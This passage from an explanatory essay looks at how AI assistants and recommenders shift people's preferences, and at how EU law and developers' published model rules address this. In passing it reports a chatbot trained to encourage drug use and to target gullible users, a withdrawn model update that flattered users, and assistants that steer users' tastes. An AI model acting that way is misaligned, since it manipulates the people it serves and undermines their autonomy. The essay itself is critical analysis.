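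Comparing averages can also hide large changes. If a system is equally likely to push a political centrist to the far left or the far right, their expected position is still the centre and Δ(t) is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would register this change because it compares whole distributions of preferences.

The hardest part, as with ParetoUD, is choosing the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It concedes that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing course involves harm such as addiction or discrimination. Even for dinner, the choice can decide the result. Suppose a diner with the assistant orders burgers 85% of the time:

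| Baseline | Burger orders under the baseline | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 25% | 60 points |
| A rival app that also promotes burgers | 80% | 5 points |
| A dietitian | 10% | 75 points |

A company would like its assistant's influence to be measured against that of a rival's assistant. If regulators allowed that, each company's measured influence would shrink as the whole industry became more manipulative. A control group can show what happens without the assistant, but no experiment can establish that having no assistant is the right basis for comparison.

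The paper adds other constraints, including that the system shouldn't increase factual errors that shape people's preferences, and that people should endorse how things went when they look back. The second has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences, since someone whose preferences were changed may endorse the change. The paper reports no experiments and doesn't specify the distance measure or the size of the budget. It suggests that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems sensible, and measuring performative power is one way to decide which systems need the strictest requirements.

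### Controls that people hold

Users can limit some influence themselves if platforms let them. Several large platforms offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling (automated analysis of personal data). Instagram and TikTok let people reset their recommendations, and Instagram also lets them view and edit a list of their inferred interests.

There is little public evidence on how many people use such controls. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed before it began, so a sizeable minority will choose one when it is easy to find. Such feeds aren't always easy to find, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram more accessible and to stop the apps from switching users back to the profiled ones.

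Some controls also do less than their labels suggest. Mozilla studied more than 20,000 YouTube users in 2022 and found that the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%.

A reset erases what a system has recorded about a person but doesn't undo any change in the person. If a year of adverts has made someone love burgers, an assistant will soon learn that preference again after a reset. A reset is more useful to someone whose tastes have changed while the system keeps catering to the old ones.

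Whether people can inspect their profile depends partly on how a system stores it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* describes some methods that add written preferences to a model's input, and others that store a user's preferences as numbers or as adjustments to the model. A person can read and correct the sentence "prefers spicy food", but couldn't interpret a list of numbers.

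Showing people their profile risks changing their preferences, since viewers' ratings move towards a displayed prediction. A diner who reads "burger lover: 97%" may come to agree with it. A record of change might work better, such as one showing that the diner ordered from nine restaurants last spring and two this spring. This would help people notice a gradual narrowing of their choices while they still want to correct it.

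### What EU law covers

The European Union has the most detailed rules on these questions. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) already apply. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a third law, the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on.

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities |
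| DSA, Article 25 | In force | Bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users |
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | In force | Makes platforms explain the main criteria behind recommendations, and very large ones offer an option without profiling |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | In force | Makes very large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from recommenders |
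| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Bans manipulative interfaces for every business that sells to consumers |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Lets adults switch off certain features that hold their attention |

The AI Act bans manipulation only when a case meets all of several conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's introductory recitals, nobody needs to have intended the harm, it can accumulate over time, and ordinary lawful advertising doesn't count as manipulation in itself.

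The ban can therefore cover slow change, but only if it involves a manipulative technique. It doesn't cover the assistant that suggests burgers one meal at a time and narrows the diner's taste through habit. The assistant that secretly promotes burgers over a year might meet the first threshold, but a narrower taste in dinner is unlikely to count as significant harm. The ban is much more likely to cover a therapy chatbot that encourages drug use, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

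The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only when the conditions on distortion and significant harm are met. Gullibility, one of the hints that chatbot used to pick its targets, isn't on this list. In consumer law, however, both the current directive on unfair commercial practices and its proposed replacement mention "credulity", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

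The DSA's duty to assess risks suits unintended change better, because it doesn't depend on a technique or an intention. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must consider how their recommenders affect matters such as mental well-being, fundamental rights and civic debate. But they don't have to measure whether people's preferences have become narrower or more alike, and a smaller dinner app doesn't have to assess these risks. Enforcement so far has concentrated on compulsive use. Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that the Commission preliminarily found in July 2026 that features of Facebook and Instagram, including personalised recommendations, may breach the DSA.

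The Digital Fairness Act would go further on design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Act and a proposed law on children's online safety would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in binding provisions. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists the features that adults could switch off: uninterrupted or automatic play, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent use, and features that simulate personal relationships. The list does not include personalised recommendation itself. The option to switch off simulated relationships could matter for chat assistants, since Shi and colleagues found that people's preferences shifted towards AI only when the conversations turned personal.

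Critics object that users would have to find the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament also want recommendations that don't rely on profiling to be the default.

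Other parts of the proposal are more relevant to the dinner assistant. If it bought meals on a diner's behalf, the diner could set its main parameters and choose which purchases to confirm, and its provider would have to disclose payments from a burger chain. Courts and regulators could also order a company to provide evidence of how a practice works and how it affects consumers, and Legal 500 notes that failing to provide it could count against the company. Such an order could give an auditor access to the company's own experiments. It is doubtful that Article 10 would cover a gradual change in taste, since it concerns interfaces that manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour, and an assistant that keeps suggesting someone's usual order may do neither.

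### What developers say their models should do

AI developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also says Claude should avoid helping to make people's views more alike, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through manipulation or by selectively leaving out viewpoints.

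These rules cover more than the law does, since they don't require significant harm. But they describe intended behaviour, and training can work against them, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. They also apply mostly to what a model does within a conversation. An assistant could answer every question honestly and without an agenda while millions of users gradually adopted its phrasing and the arguments it used most often. Under Anthropic's constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That test is reasonable for someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, but it is less reliable when the assistant has already changed what the person would endorse.
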